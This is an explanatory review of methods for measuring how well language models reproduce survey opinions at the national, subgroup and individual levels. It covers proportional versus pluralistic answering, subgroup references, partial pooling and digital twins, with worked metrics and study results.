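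The training carried over to Pew questions, which come from a separate survey. But the answers of every model Cao and colleagues tested, trained or not, varied less from country to country than people's do. They advise against using language models to simulate survey distributions for now. Their models are old, so the distances are little evidence of what is possible in late 2026. The random-country control is still worth running on newer models, because a model can have a low average distance while capturing little about any particular country.

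### Should an assistant answer in proportion?

The argument so far has assumed that reproducing a country's opinions is desirable. Durmus and colleagues measure whose views a model reflects but take no position on the ideal level of cultural representation. For an assistant that answers people's questions, there are good reasons to doubt that matching the proportions of opinion in a country is the right goal.

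Wagner and Abend use the shape of the Earth as their example. In a 2022 survey of American adults, roughly 80% said the Earth is round, 10% said it is flat, and 10% were unsure. When evidence settles a question, as it does here, a poll shows only what people believe. An assistant that answered in the survey's proportions would confidently tell about one user in ten that the Earth is flat.

Moral questions offer no comparable body of evidence, but popularity isn't a good guide to them either. GlobalOpinionQA includes the statement that men make better business executives than women. A proportional assistant would endorse it to some users and reject it to others, at rates matching opinion in the country it represented. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that such a model repeats common opinions more often even if they are harmful, and *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) warns that mirroring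 a population can amplify its biases. Sorensen and colleagues suggest restricting the model to reasonable answers. That would help, but the model would no longer reproduce the population, and someone would have to decide which answers to leave out.

Wagner and Abend's other objection applies even if every opinion is legitimate. A user who asks once gets one answer, so the proportions appear only across many conversations, which no single user sees. If opinion is split 60 to 40, two people who ask the same question will get different answers 48% of the time, and neither will learn that the country is divided.

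Proportional answers do have an advantage over always giving the majority view. With a 60–40 split, a majority-only assistant would never express the view of the 40%. Durmus and colleagues worry that models could make people's beliefs more uniform in this way. But an assistant can also avoid this by describing both views to everyone.

### Covering the reasonable views in one answer

Wagner and Abend prefer that option. Their model answer on the Earth's shape says that most people believe it is round, that the evidence supports them, and that a minority believes it is flat. This is close to Overton pluralism, the aim of presenting all reasonable views together.

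Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, turned the aim into a test called OvertonBench. They recruited 1,208 people in the United States and chose 60 questions on which people's values differ. Each participant took three of the questions. For each one, they wrote down their own view, rated how well the answers of eight models represented it on a scale from 1 to 5, and voted on statements by other participants. People who voted alike formed a group, and each group counted as one viewpoint. A model covered a viewpoint if that group's average rating was at least 4. Its score is the proportion of viewpoints covered, averaged over the questions:

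$$\mathrm{OvertonScore} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\text{viewpoints covered on question } i}{\text{all viewpoints on question } i}$$

On gun control, the participants fell into six groups. An answer that satisfied only the 61% who wanted stricter laws and a mixed group of about 5% would score 2 out of 6, or 0.33. A weighted version counts each viewpoint by the share of people who hold it, so the same answer would score about 0.66.

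The eight models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored between 0.35 and 0.41 out of 1. Newer models have since replaced all eight. When a viewpoint counted as covered if any of the eight models covered it, the score rose only to 0.687. On the weighted version, the models averaged 0.48, and all but one scored below 0.524, the score for an answer that satisfies only the largest group.

A model can get a low score without leaving any views out. Poole-Dayan and colleagues note that people who share a view can disagree about whether an answer represents it. Someone may also give a low rating to an answer in which a fair statement of their view is followed by five paragraphs on other people's views.

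The unweighted coverage score counts the 5% view on gun control as much as the 61% view, and an answer that gives them equal space could make them look equally popular. Sorensen and colleagues propose telling the reader how much support each view has. A model needs the response distribution to do this accurately, but it states the survey shares in its answer rather than giving each view as often as survey respondents do.

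### Simulation and steering

A model that stands in for survey respondents still needs to match the proportions of people who give each answer. Each respondent picks one option, so a balanced essay on gun control doesn't help a researcher who wants to know how many people will pick each one. Sorensen and colleagues consider distributional pluralism crucial for such uses, which include testing a questionnaire before fielding it.

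Wagner and Abend recommend asking the model for the probabilities instead of relying on its own random choices to produce the proportions. If a model reports a 60–40 split, an ordinary program can draw a thousand simulated respondents from it. They concede that models often state inaccurate percentages, but see this as a gap in knowledge or reasoning that better models could close. On this view, a good simulator needs an accurate estimate of the country's distribution and can still give users a consistent answer when it acts as an assistant.

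Steering a model towards a country also requires knowing what share of its people gave each answer. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of mentioning a country to four models, using 101 questions from the World Values Survey. Telling GPT-5.4 that the user came from the country reduced its distance from the human answers by 0.007. Asking it to answer as a person from there reduced the distance by 0.031, and asking it to predict how such a person would answer reduced it by 0.073. Prediction also worked best for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, while for Claude Sonnet 4.6, prediction and the persona each reduced the distance by 0.019.

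With the best of these prompts, GPT-5.4 was still 0.270 away from the human answers. Wedgwood and colleagues collected one answer for each combination of model, prompt, question and setting, and compared it with the full distribution of human answers. In the invented country where a quarter of people choose each of four options, even the best single answer has an Earth Mover's Distance of 0.33. Some of GPT-5.4's remaining distance therefore reflects disagreement among people that no single answer could match.

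## The case for subgroups as the target

A model can match a country's response distribution exactly and still match none of the groups who live there. In the invented country, a model that gives each of the four answers a quarter of the time has a perfect national score, but its total variation distance from each of groups A and B is 0.20. Small groups barely affect the national score. If a religious minority makes up 5% of the population and a model gets all of that group's answers wrong, the national shares move by five percentage points at most. Supporters of subgroup targets therefore want a separate reference distribution for the poor, the religious, the old and any other group whose views a model might misstate.

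A model can represent some subgroups much less accurately than others. In *Random Silicon Sampling*, Sun, Lee and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 play 5,441 American voters, with traits drawn at random to match the make-up of a real election survey. Across ten runs, between 56.6% and 58.0% of the simulated voters chose Joe Biden in 2020, compared with 58.9% of the real respondents. On ten other questions, however, the simulated answers diverged from the real ones about two and a half times as much for Black respondents as for White respondents.

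### The 60 groups of OpinionQA

Santurkar and colleagues compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with each of the 60 groups in OpinionQA, and with the US public as a whole. Every group's opinions were closer to the public's than any model's were. All nine models poorly reflected the opinions of some groups, including people aged 65 and over, widowed people, Mormons and people who often attend religious services.

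Models trained only on internet text came closest to people with lower incomes and moderate politics. OpenAI's models with further training on human feedback leaned towards liberal, educated and well-off people. One of the internet-text models, ada, had a similarity score of 0.833 with people earning under $30,000 and 0.807 with those earning $100,000 or more. For text-davinci-003, which had the further training, the order was reversed, at 0.692 and 0.708. The workers who rated answers for OpenAI were mostly young and college-educated, and almost none were over 65. Santurkar and colleagues note that these workers resemble the people the models leaned towards, but don't claim that this caused the shift.

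The difference between income groups is small compared with the drop for everyone. The drop probably occurred because text-davinci-003 usually put more than 99% of its probability on one answer. On contentious topics, its answers resembled the most common answers of liberals and moderates. For example, it expressed near-unanimous approval of Joe Biden. An evaluator who checked only the top answer would have concluded that the model represented Democrats very well. The argument for using a country's full range of answers therefore applies to groups too.

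A model's default answers cannot match every group when the groups differ. Groups A and B are 0.40 apart, so the distances from any one set of answers to the two groups must add up to at least 0.40. If the two distances are equal, each is at least 0.20. Group references can still show which group the default answers are closer to. A steered model can match every group, at least in principle, because it can answer differently for each one.

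Santurkar and colleagues tested steering on 500 contentious questions and 22 groups. Most models' answers moved closer to those of the group named in the prompt, but by a similar amount for every group, so the models still represented some groups better than others.

### SubPOP

*Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) uses training instead. Its dataset, SubPOP, pairs 3,362 questions with the answers of 22 American groups, giving about 70,000 response distributions. The training questions come from Pew polls outside OpinionQA, and 133 test questions come from the General Social Survey, a separate US study. Each prompt gives the model a question and a group, such as people living in the South, and training moves the model's answer probabilities towards the shares of that group who chose each answer. The loss is the same Kullback–Leibler divergence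 that Cao and colleagues used for countries.

Training reduced the average Earth Mover's Distance on OpinionQA by 32% to 46% compared with the best alternative method. It also helped with groups that were not in the training data, as these results for Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, show:

| Group | In the training data | Noise floor | Prompt only | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than high school | Yes | 0.043 | 0.161 | 0.101 |
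| High school graduate | No | 0.017 | 0.144 | 0.092 |
| Aged 18–29 | No | 0.023 | 0.185 | 0.096 |
| Aged 65 and over | No | 0.013 | 0.195 | 0.115 |

The noise floor is the distance that would remain even for a perfect model, because each group's sample is finite. For the 22 groups in the training data, training closed between 38% and 54% of the gap between the prompted model's distance and this floor. Suh and colleagues suspect that the gains were even because every group had the same number of training examples.

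A model could also improve by learning how Americans in general answer and ignoring the group in the prompt. To check this, Suh and colleagues compared the model's answers for one education level with real people's answers at another. Among people, disagreement grows with the difference in schooling. The trained model, unlike the untrained one, reproduced this pattern, although it had seen only two education groups. The remaining errors were several times the noise floor. Suh and colleagues estimated that Mistral 7B, another of their models, would need 25 times as much data to reduce its error from 0.096 to 0.07.

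### Countries and social groups in Europe

OpinionQA and SubPOP cover one country, so they can't show whether social groups matter more or less than nationality. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, studied that question using the 2023–24 round of the European Social Survey, which has 50,116 respondents in 29 European countries and Israel. They used 47 questions on topics such as trust, climate change, gay rights and personal values, and 15 traits, including education, income, occupation, religion and time spent online.

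They put each question to ten models 20 times, in English and without a persona, and kept each model's most common answer. The models included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4. Wightman and colleagues dropped eight items that at least one model never answered. On each question, the alignment score between a person and a model is

$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{|x - y|}{K}$$

where $x$ is the person's answer, $y$ is the model's and $K$ is the number of options. On a five-point question, a person who answers 4 when the model answers 2 scores 0.6. Averaging over questions gives each person one score per model, and averaging over people gives the score of a group or country.

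The average score ranged from 0.581 to 0.745, depending on the model. Wightman and colleagues warn against reading much into these levels, which shifted when they resampled the models' answers. A model that favours the middle of the scale also has an advantage, since nobody is very far from it. The differences between groups were more stable:

| Comparison | Difference in average score |
|---|---|
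| Sweden and Bulgaria | 0.0896 |
| Protestants, compared with Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians | 0.051 |
| Most and least comfortable with their household income | 0.0385 |
| Women and men | 0.0095 |

Swedes, Protestants, women and the financially comfortable were closer to the models. Scores tended to rise with education and interest in politics, and Muslims had the lowest average of any social group. The gap between Sweden and Bulgaria was wider than that between any two groups defined by the same trait. This comparison favours countries somewhat, because the highest and lowest of 30 groups will usually be farther apart than those of two or ten.

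Countries also differ in their mix of people, and Bulgaria's low score might just reflect its religious or economic make-up. To test this, Wightman and colleagues estimated how likely a person with given traits was to live in each country. They gave more weight to respondents who were unusual for their country, so that every country had roughly the same mix. The spread of country averages hardly changed. For GPT-5.5, the standard deviation fell from 0.0249 to 0.0241, and the largest fall for any model was from 0.0168 to 0.0143. But the reweighting didn't balance the countries completely, and it worked worst for religious denomination, the trait with the widest gap.

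Wightman and colleagues then predicted each person's score from country, from the 15 traits, and from both. Country alone explained 7.3% of the variation in scores for Mistral Large, 27.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, and between 15% and 22% for the other eight models. For every model, country explained at least about as much of the variation as all 15 traits together. Country and traits combined explained 27.8% to 42.8%, depending on the model.

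The result was different for the survey's 21 items based on Schwartz's theory of values, which ask how much respondents resemble someone who, say, wants to be rich or follows traditions. For six of the ten models, country explained much less of the variation on these items than the traits did. Country explained much more only for Claude Opus 4.6. The full set of questions covers many current political issues, and Wightman and colleagues suggest that answers to these may mainly reflect a country's political climate and media.

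Defenders of national references can fairly claim that a country is more than the mix of social groups in it, and that an evaluator who drops nationality loses a lot. But adding the traits improved the predictions substantially, so their opponents can fairly reply that a national reference isn't enough. On basic values, the usual subject of the dispute, the traits often mattered more than nationality. Country and traits together still left more than half of the variation unexplained in every model, which supports neither side.

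These percentages describe how close people are to the models, not how much people differ from one another. Suppose a model answers 3 on a five-point question, young people answer 2 and old people answer 4. Both age groups score 0.8, so age explains none of the variation in scores, even though the groups disagree by two points.

### Single traits and crossed traits

The simplest way to define groups is to take one trait at a time, as OpinionQA does. This gives large samples, but a person belongs to many such groups, and a model could represent both women and Muslims well overall while representing Muslim women badly.

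Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, examined what happens when traits are combined. They used 15 Pew polls and every combination of up to three traits with at least 20 respondents. For a group $g$, they calculated its tilt, which is the difference between its response distribution and that of the whole public:

$$s_g = p_g - p_{\text{public}}$$

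When asked about paying bills, 34% of Americans said they worried a lot, but only 12% of those earning $100,000 or more did, a tilt of −22 points. If renters had a tilt of +10 points, adding both tilts to the national figure would predict that 22% of high-earning renters worry a lot.

In real groups, the tilts from single traits add up almost exactly. Rennard and Xypolopoulos estimated how much of each single-trait tilt appeared in the combined group, and the median was 0.95 for both traits, where 1 would mean perfect addition. Wightman and colleagues found something similar in Europe, where a method that could detect effects specific to combinations of traits predicted scores little better than one that just added the traits up. Groups whose members share more traits also differ more from the public. Their squared distance from the public was 2.5 times as large for three traits as for one,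 so single-trait references understate how distinctive some people's views are.

When a prompt gave two traits, a model's errors usually resembled the errors it made with just one of them, so models did not add traits in this way. Across eight models, one trait accounted for the errors better than the sum of both in 75% to 82% of cases, including 79.1% for GPT-5.5 and 77.8% for Claude Sonnet 5. In simulated cases based on GPT-4o-mini, the figure was about 40% when both traits had an effect and 84% when only one did. An evaluator who tested one trait at a time would miss this failure.

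Crossing traits quickly leaves few people in each cell. A Pew poll contains about thirty Black Republicans, so the margin of error for a share near 50% is about 18 percentage points. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) reports that a model's error for the worst-represented racial group rose when evaluators split the groups further by gender, age or education. Much of the increase came from having fewer people in each cell, and according to a statistical test, the increase for race and gender was due to sampling noise in some elections. But one error recurred across elections and models, including in some larger cells. The models underestimated the Democratic vote share by 15 to 22 points among Hispanic men and among Hispanic voters with at most a high school education.

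Evaluators can avoid cells with too few respondents by using very broad traits. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli, 2026) compares models with groups defined by continent, type of residential area and education. Such groups can draw respondents from many countries, but they group Swedes with Bulgarians who have similar education and live in similar areas.

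### Borrowing strength across cells

Statisticians have long had a better answer to thin cells, known as partial pooling. It combines what the people in a cell said with what their traits would lead one to expect. In a simple version, the estimate for cell $c$ is

$$\hat{y}_c = \frac{n_c}{n_c + k}\,\bar{y}_c + \frac{k}{n_c + k}\,\mu_c$$

where $\bar{y}_c$ is the average answer of the $n_c$ people in the cell, $\mu_c$ is the prediction from their traits, and $k$ sets how much the prediction counts. Suppose 60% of a cell says yes, the prediction is 40%, and $k$ is 30. With 30 people in the cell, the estimate is 50%. With 300 people, it is 58%, because the cell's own answers then count for much more.

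Political scientists use this idea in multilevel regression with poststratification, the standard method for estimating opinion in US states from national polls. As *Bounding MrP* (2026) explains, a researcher first fits a model that predicts the answer in every cell, such as women aged 30 to 49 with a degree in Ohio. The researcher then averages the cell predictions $y_c$, weighting each by the cell's share $\pi_c$ of the area's population:

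$$\theta_g = \sum_{c} \pi_c\, y_c$$

The weights require census counts for every combination of traits in each area, such as the number of women graduates in Ohio. Separate totals for women and graduates aren't enough. A reference for one cell needs only the prediction, but a reference for all graduates in Ohio also needs the weights.

Kim (2026), in *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates*, tested partial pooling on a South Korean media-use survey of 8,675 people, divided into 14 cells by sex and age. Kim drew small samples, estimated how many people in each cell used services such as YouTube, and checked the estimates against the whole survey. With 100 respondents, partial pooling was as accurate as simple averages from about 400. Simulated respondents from a language model did not beat it when Kim used them in the usual ways, as a starting estimate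 or with a correction for their bias. Adding their answers to the pooling model as another predictor did help, but only for cells with no real respondents, and with one of the two language models only when the sample was very small.

Age predicts media use well, so this is an easy case for the method. Kim cites earlier work on 89 political issues where the method's advantage depended on strong predictors and an adequate sample. The uncertainty ranges in Kim's own test were also too narrow, so they missed the true value too often.

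Partial pooling also builds an assumption into the reference. If the prediction only adds up the effects of separate traits, it pulls the estimate for a small group with unusual views towards the sum of those effects. A language model that makes the same assumption would then look more accurate than it is. The near-additive pattern that Rennard and Xypolopoulos found makes this less worrying for American opinion polls, but they don't claim it holds elsewhere.

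### Groups based on answers

Every method so far starts from traits that a survey happens to record. Wightman and colleagues acknowledge that people who hold a minority view may have none of these traits in common. An alternative is to group people by their answers, as Witte and colleagues did with their value types.

Anthropologists have a related tool, cultural consensus theory, which tests whether a population shares one set of answers at all. Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, applied it to the World Values Survey in ten countries and 12 subject areas. The method correlates the answers of every pair of respondents, then finds the single pattern that best accounts for these correlations. If $\lambda_1$ is the strength of that pattern (the largest eigenvalue of the table of correlations) and $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_N$ are the strengths of all the patterns,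 the share it explains is

$$\mathrm{VE} = \frac{\lambda_1}{\sum_{r=1}^{N} \lambda_r}$$

A high share means people largely agree on the answers. The method also scores each person by how closely they follow the shared pattern and gives higher scorers more weight in the consensus answer.

Pothugunta and Lalor ran the same analysis on ten models, including GPT-4o, with six prompts each. On corruption, the models' consensus answers matched people's on 80% of questions in five ethnically diverse countries and on 88% in five more homogeneous ones. But the models agreed with one another more than people did, by 0.228 VE in the diverse countries and 0.121 in the homogeneous ones. On science and technology, the models again agreed more than people did, and their consensus answers matched people's on fewer than half of the questions. On happiness, the models agreed much less than people in the homogeneous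 countries did.

This method does not divide people into groups, but it can show where a single national reference is doubtful, because a weak consensus may mean that a country contains several groups with different views. Ethnic diversity seems a poor substitute for this check. The match between the models' consensus answers and people's did not differ significantly between ethnically diverse and homogeneous countries in any of the 12 areas, although the test was weak, with only five countries of each kind.

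Grouping people by their answers risks circularity. If an evaluator forms groups from people's answers on abortion and then tests a model on abortion, the groups will look sharply divided simply because of how the evaluator made them. The grouping questions and the test questions need to be different.

### Predicting a group's departure from its country

National and group references can also be used together. The system in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* starts from the national response distribution and predicts how a group differs from it. It was trained on more than 12 million published group-level distributions from about 40 countries.

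Before training the language model, its author chose a simple statistical rule as the baseline it had to beat. The rule takes the national figure and adds the group's usual difference from it on earlier questions with the same answer format. On the 278 questions held back from training, the average total variation distance was 0.045 for the language model and 0.051 for the rule. In a sample of newer opinion surveys, 382 group differences were larger than sampling noise would explain. The language model got the direction of 84% of them right, compared with 77% for the rule and 79% to 83% for Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

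The advantage depended on familiar material. On entirely new questions, the two Claude models had smaller errors (0.037 and 0.033) than the system (0.047). On surveys fielded after the release of the underlying model, repeating a group's last published departure worked better than the system did. The author runs the company that sells the system and discloses neither the sources nor the details of the training, so others can't reproduce the results exactly.

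The national figure alone was 0.056 away from the groups' figures on those 278 questions, so the typical European group in these statistics is close to its country. Most of any model's score for a group therefore comes from matching the national figure. *Population Fidelity* (2026) likewise found that models come near the centre of a survey but miss the differences between groups.

This casts some doubt on SubPOP's results, because Suh and colleagues did not compare their models with the national figure. In the Pew polls that Rennard and Xypolopoulos analysed, religious groups differed most from the whole public, with an average total variation distance of 0.088. The trained models' scaled Earth Mover's Distance on OpinionQA was between 0.094 and 0.106. That measure is never larger than the total variation distance, so repeating the national figure might have done about as well. This is only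 a possibility, because SubPOP's test used especially contentious questions, on which groups probably differ more. Any study of group targets should still compare its models with the national figure.

### The objection from stereotypes

Critics worry that group targets teach models to reduce people to a category. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) describes this as treating "identity as destiny". The danger is real, since text-davinci-003 portrayed Democrats as nearly unanimous.

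Supporters of subgroup targets can reply that a stereotype is a mistaken belief about how a group's opinions are distributed, and that evaluators need the real distribution to expose it. Rennard and Xypolopoulos could measure exaggeration only because they had group references. The average distance between a political party's supporters and the whole public was 0.071 in their data but 0.130 in GPT-4o-mini's output. For men and women, the distance was 0.039 in the data and 0.074 in the output. A national reference can easily miss such errors, because a model that makes Democrats too liberal and Republicans too conservative may still get the national shares right.

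The reply works only if the reference preserves the disagreement within each group. *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (2026), a study of Singapore, had models predict each subgroup's most common answer, and it lists the silencing of minority views within subgroups among its limitations. Such a target rewards a model for always giving the majority answer, which is what the critics fear. Using each subgroup's full distribution of answers as the target would penalise a model for doing this.

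Even a perfectly accurate group distribution doesn't justify guessing what a particular user thinks. If 70% of a religious group opposes divorce, an assistant that assumes every member does will be wrong about 30% of them.

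## The case for matching individuals

Supporters of individual-level matching argue that a model represents people only if it can give a particular person's answer, because individuals, rather than groups, hold values. If 70% of a religious group opposes divorce, that figure is a tally of its members' answers, and no member holds the view "70% opposed to divorce". A model given only a person's religion could answer "opposed" for every member and be right about 70% of them. To be right about the other 30% as well, it needs more information about each person.

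An evaluator who matches individuals doesn't have to decide which traits define a group. This is an advantage because country and 15 recorded traits together explained less than half of the variation in Wightman and colleagues' alignment scores. Matching individuals is also the most demanding of the four targets.

### How the test works

1. Collect a record of each person, such as a long interview or their answers to a questionnaire.
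2. Ask the person further questions and keep those answers from the model. Drop any question that repeats something in the record.
3. Put the record in the model's prompt and tell it to answer the held-out questions as that person would.
4. Count how often the model's answer matches the person's. For ratings and sums of money, evaluators usually measure the size of the error instead.
5. Ask the person the same questions again, typically two weeks later, and divide the model's accuracy by the person's own consistency:

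$$\text{normalised accuracy} = \frac{\text{share of answers the model matches}}{\text{share of answers the person repeats}}$$

If someone repeats 80% of their answers and the model matches 68%, the normalised accuracy is 0.85.

Researchers often call such a model a digital twin. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) points out that no record captures a person fully, so even a good twin can only approximate that person.

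### Interviews with a thousand Americans

The best-known experiment is *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer spoke with each of 1,052 US adults for about two hours, about topics from their life story to their views on policing. The participants then answered the General Social Survey and a personality questionnaire, and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

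Given a participant's transcript, GPT-4o matched 69% of that person's survey answers. Participants repeated 81% of their own answers when they retook the survey, and dividing 69 by 81 gives the widely quoted figure of 85%. When GPT-4o was given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology, this ratio was 71%.

GPT-4o is now outdated, and in November 2026 Park and colleagues published a revision that uses Claude Opus 5.5. They also removed 27 survey questions that closely resembled interview questions and added simple baselines. The last column below shows what share of the gap between the most common answer and the person's own retest each method closed.

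| Method | Exact matches | Normalised accuracy | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest answer to each question | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0% |
| Demographics only | 60.4% | 0.76 | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.87 | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 | 67% |
| Smaller model trained on participants' answers | 75.2% | 0.95 | 79% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 1 | 100% |

A program that always gives the most common answer, with no information about individuals, already has a normalised accuracy of 0.75, so a score of 0.85 is less impressive than it sounds. But the interviews closed half of the gap, while demographics closed almost none of it. This is good evidence that the interviews gave the model information about individuals that their demographic traits did not.

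Some of this was simple retrieval, because the interviews contained the answer to about one survey question in ten. They also gave the model a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. A participant who mentions being a full-time student, for example, probably has no supervisor at work.

The results for personality were similar. On a five-point scale, the average error was 0.65 with demographics only, no better than predicting the sample average for everyone. It fell to 0.47 with interviews and surveys, compared with 0.30 when participants retook the test themselves.

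Predictions were much worse for the economic games. The model with interviews and surveys had an error of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, while predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. On average, the model's choices were closer than people's to those of a player who only maximises earnings. What people say about their values in an interview may be a poor guide to what they do when money is at stake.

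Three members of the research team later co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour. They designed the study and collected the data before founding it.

### Digital twins on new questions

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, 2025) introduced a public dataset for building twins of 2,058 Americans. Each participant spent about 2.4 hours answering 500 questions on personality, economic preferences, reasoning and other topics. In the first test, the twins were 72% accurate, which is 88% of the participants' own consistency on retest. But that test included no comparison with demographics alone.

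In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. GPT-4.1 answered as each person's twin. They measured accuracy as 1 minus the average error divided by the scale's range, so a twin that answers 6 on a seven-point scale when the person answers 5 scores 0.83.

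| What the model knew | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic traits | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Predictions were only 0.002 more accurate with hundreds of answers about a person than with demographics, and the difference was not statistically significant. But this accuracy measure can give high scores to uninformative predictions. If people's answers were spread evenly along a scale, a model that always chose the midpoint would score 0.75.

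The correlation measures whether twins rank people in the right order, and the extra answers did improve it. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. Demographic twins might answer 3 for both, and full twins 3 and 5. Both pairs are off by one point on average, but only the full twins show which person feels less in control. Even so, a correlation of 0.197 is weak. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and other models, and the best correlation from any set-up was 0.232.

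The two research teams also disagree about whether twins capture individuals. In the 2025 study, a twin's answers were closer to those of a model with no personal information than to the actual person's. The 2026 revision found the same pattern for demographic prompts. When prompted with interviews and surveys, however, Claude Opus 5.5 agreed with the person 73% of the time and with the no-information model 64% of the time.

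The newer model may explain some of this difference, but the choice of questions probably matters more. A long interview about someone's life and opinions is directly relevant to many General Social Survey questions, while a personality test has little to do with hiring algorithms. The poor results on the economic games fit this explanation. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) also concludes that more data about a person doesn't by itself produce a faithful twin. In the Dutch panel that Jia and colleagues studied, personal information raised exact matches by only about five percentage points.

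The best way to present the record to the model is also unclear. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) notes that summarising interviews barely reduced accuracy, while a summary of the Twin-2K-500 answers did worse than the full record. But Peng and colleagues found that a summary about a tenth as long worked nearly as well in their new studies.

### Describing a person's values

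A record of hundreds of answers is hard to read or correct. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) replaces it with a short description in ordinary language. A language model reads some of a person's ratings and describes the values that could explain them. A model then uses this profile to predict the person's other ratings. The profiles kept at least 70% of the useful information in the ratings and were more informative than demographics. The 70% is measured against the information a model could get from the sampled ratings, which may be much less than everything that shapes a person's judgments.

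In *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, Sorensen (2025) used the profiles to sort people into clusters, which predicted ratings far better than demographic groupings of the same size. This supports the claim that demographic traits are a poor substitute for a person's values, but it also suggests that well-chosen groups can capture some of what individuals have in common.

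The same work found that the usual training to follow instructions makes models worse at adapting to a person's subjective judgments. Sorensen developed an alternative, Spectrum Tuning, which trains a model on more than 40 datasets where it must use examples to infer whose judgments or what range of outputs to imitate. A system built on this method had the best results at the time in predicting individuals' judgments.

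### Why the best guess can distort the population

Perfect predictions of individuals would add up to the right population, but imperfect ones may not. In the invented country, 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of group A choose answers 1 to 4. Suppose a model knows only that a person belongs to group A. If it draws its answers in the group's proportions, it matches the person 30% of the time:

$$0.1^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.30$$

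If the model always answers 4, the most common answer, it matches 40% of the time. In group B, where the proportions are reversed, it also matches 40% of the time if it always answers 1.

| | Individual matches | Pooled population |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | – | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |
| Model that draws in proportion | 30% | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |
| Model that gives the commonest answer | 40% | (0.5, 0, 0, 0.5) |

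The model with the better individual score predicts that everyone in the country gives one of two extreme answers. An evaluator who looked only at exact matches would choose the wrong model for estimating public opinion.

Scoring by the size of the error has the opposite effect. The median then gives the smallest average error, and it is 3 for group A and 2 for group B. The pooled population becomes (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0), with no extreme answers.

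The less a model knows about people, the narrower such guesses become. If a model gives the best possible estimate of each person's average answer, and these estimates correlate with the real answers at $r$, then

$$\mathrm{SD}(\text{estimates}) = r \times \mathrm{SD}(\text{real answers})$$

At a correlation of 0.20, the estimates would have only a fifth of the real spread. The twins in the 19 new studies varied less than people on 154 of 164 outcomes. We should expect some of that narrowness from a cautious forecaster with little information, so it isn't necessarily peculiar to language models.

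Other experiments confirm that a model can predict individuals more accurately than another model but represent the population less accurately. In *AlignSurvey*, Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) had models predict whether people held a positive, neutral or negative attitude on various social topics. With a few examples in the prompt, GPT-4o matched 42.7% of individuals and Mistral-7B matched 39.8%. But GPT-4o's distance from the groups' response distributions was 1.18, almost four times Mistral-7B's 0.30.

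Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys*, used language models to predict the answers of 100 World Values Survey respondents from demographics alone, and found accuracy only slightly above chance. On political questions, GPT-4o-mini matched 41% of answers whether or not it first wrote out several viewpoints for each trait, but writing them out increased the distance between its answer distribution and the real one from 0.63 to 0.96.

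### Does a panel of twins add up?

Defenders of individual matching can reply that the distortion comes from having too little information about each person. In group A, the model had only each person's group to predict from. With a complete record of each person, it could predict who would answer 1 and who would answer 4, and its predictions would match the population's distribution.

The 2026 results partly support this reply. The standard deviation of the simulated answers was 0.70 times that of the participants' answers with demographics only, and 0.87 times with interviews and surveys. The average distance between the simulated and real distributions fell by about half, from 0.31 to 0.16 steps on the answer scale.

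The simulated people were still too consistent in their politics. The average correlation between their attitudes and their ideology was 0.38, compared with 0.26 for the real participants and 0.57 for the demographic simulations. A poll of the simulated people would exaggerate how neatly opinions divide between left and right. Park and colleagues warn that accuracy for individuals "does not guarantee fidelity for a population".

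The Pew Research Center tested digital twins as a replacement for polls. The twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults (Smith, 2026, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*). They also tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal (Smith, 2026, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*). Guessing the most likely answer could produce both errors, because it widens the gap between groups whose most common answers differ and makes an answer look unanimous when it is the most common one in every group.

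One remedy is to ask the model for probabilities instead of a single answer and average them over the panel, as Abels and colleagues did with their personas. In the invented country, a model that gave everyone their group's probabilities would recover the national distribution exactly, even though it couldn't predict each person's choice. Scoring rules that grade these probabilities also remove the incentive to always give the most common answer. But the probabilities must be accurate, and a model that is too sure of each person's answer will still get the population wrong.

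### Unstable answers

About one in five survey answers changed when participants answered again two weeks later, so it is unclear which answer a model should match. Researchers usually handle this by dividing the model's accuracy by the participants' retest consistency, which avoids penalizing the model for changes that nobody could have predicted.

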